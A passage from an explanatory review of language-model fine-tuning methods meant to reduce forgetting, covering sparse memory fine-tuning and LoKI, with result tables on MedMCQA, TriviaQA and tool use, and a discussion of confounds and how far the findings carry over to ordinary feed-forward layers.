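Most developers start from a pretrained model without a memory layer. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memories with 16,384 slots each at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained the new parts on 50,000 assistant responses to get them working. They then trained the model on 60,000 four-choice medical exam questions from MedMCQA, updating at most 512 values per memory at each step.

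They compared TF-IDF with a rule based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For each slot, it computes

p log(p / q)

where p is the slot's share of reads in the current batch and q is its share in background text. TF-IDF counts how many background batches read a slot at all, whereas this rule also takes account of how often they read it.

Here are the results, averaged over several training runs. Higher perplexity on WikiText and lower accuracy on TriviaQA indicate forgetting:

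| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Added memory, KL | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Added memory with trainable strength, KL | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| Added memory with trainable strength, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.5 | 24.5% |
| Memory instead of feed-forward layers, KL | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
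| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

With the KL rule, the added memory caused almost no measurable forgetting, but it learned less than half as much as full fine-tuning (2.5 points against 5.4). With TF-IDF, the original rule, it learned almost nothing unless training could also adjust how strongly the memory affected the model. That adjustment increased learning under both rules but lowered TriviaQA accuracy.

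LoRA and full fine-tuning learned more and forgot more than sparse memory fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show which method forgets least for the same amount of learning. LoRA might also have preserved most of the old knowledge if its settings had limited it to a gain of 2.5 points. Lin and colleagues addressed this by trying many settings for each method, and sparse memory fine-tuning still gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Gupta and colleagues also note that they didn't separate the effect of the sparse updates from that of the preparatory training.

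Replacing the feed-forward layers with memories did much worse than adding memories beside them. Qwen had learned to depend on the three layers that Gupta and colleagues removed, and training on 50,000 assistant responses wasn't enough to restore what those layers did. This doesn't contradict the results of Lin and colleagues, because their model had its memory from the beginning of pretraining.

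*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also adds memory layers to pretrained models and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Full fine-tuning learned little there and did much worse on school math problems. Full fine-tuning learned well in the other two papers, so its settings here may have been unsuitable, which would exaggerate the advantage of the memory layers.

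### How far this carries over to ordinary layers

The success of sparse memory fine-tuning supports one part of the memory account, namely that a key-value memory can store new facts with little harm to old ones if each fact changes only a few values and the model seldom uses those values for other text.

Lin and colleagues' result may not extend to ordinary feed-forward layers. For each token, their memory layer reads at most 128 of its million slots, or about 0.01%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, up to half of a layer's cells were active at once, and in a gated layer almost every cell has at least a small coefficient. Changing one value in an ordinary layer therefore affects far more texts, and there may be few cells that general text doesn't use.

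The added memories are even weaker evidence about ordinary layers, because Gupta and colleagues froze Qwen's own feed-forward layers in those versions, so training could not change what they stored. Training could disturb old answers only through the memory's additional output.

### Selecting parts of the original weights

*LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) applied selective training to ordinary feed-forward layers. It uses MMLU questions to score how much each part of a down projection contributes to the model's existing abilities, much as Dai and colleagues scored knowledge neurons. It then trains only the lowest-scoring parts, selecting the same number in every layer.

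Wang and colleagues call these parts "knowledge vectors". Each one contains a single coordinate from the value of every memory cell in a layer, rather than the whole value of one cell. Suppose a layer has two cells with the values (2, 0.5) and (1, 3). Its knowledge vectors are (2, 1), the first coordinates of both values, and (0.5, 3), the second coordinates. If the first coordinate is the score for "Paris", training the first knowledge vector can change how strongly every cell in the layer promotes "Paris". LoKI therefore selects which coordinates of the hidden state the new training can affect, rather than which memories to change.

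Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to call software tools and measured its losses on six other tests, including factual questions, math and coding:

| Method | Trainable parameters | Tool-use accuracy | Average loss on other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | 42 million | 58.3% | 16.1% |
| DoRA, a variant of LoRA | 43 million | 58.9% | 4.9% |
| LoKI, 10% of each down projection | 188 million | 56.8% | 0.3% |
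| LoKI, 30% of each down projection | 563 million | 58.9% | 1.2% |
| LoKI, 30%, combined with LoRA | 16 million | 57.2% | 1.3% |

When LoKI trained 30% of each matrix, it matched DoRA on the task and caused less forgetting, despite training 13 times as many parameters. Forgetting therefore depends on more than the number of parameters trained. The LoRA model came from the creators of the tool-use data, so its greater forgetting may partly reflect different training settings.

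In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to rank search results. LoKI lowered general test scores by an average of only 0.5%, against 84% for full fine-tuning, but it preserved factual knowledge less well than general performance. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 24.4% to 20.1%, a relative drop of about a sixth. The average stayed low because a rise in the HellaSwag score, from 31.0% to 38.4%, offset most of the losses.

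The scores identify some important units in the network. When Wang and colleagues set the highest-scoring 1% of units in Llama to zero, average performance on the six tests fell by 37%. Doing the same to the lowest-scoring 1% reduced it by 11%. That is still a large loss for units that are supposed to contribute little, so they aren't just spare capacity.

Spreading the changes across layers seems to matter more than choosing units by their scores. When Wang and colleagues trained 10% of the units in Qwen, the average loss was 8.9% if they chose an equal number of low-scoring units from every layer. When they chose units from the whole network regardless of layer, the loss was 30.5% for the lowest-scoring units and 39.0% for the highest-scoring ones. Training the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer would show how much of LoKI's benefit comes from knowing which units contribute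 least.
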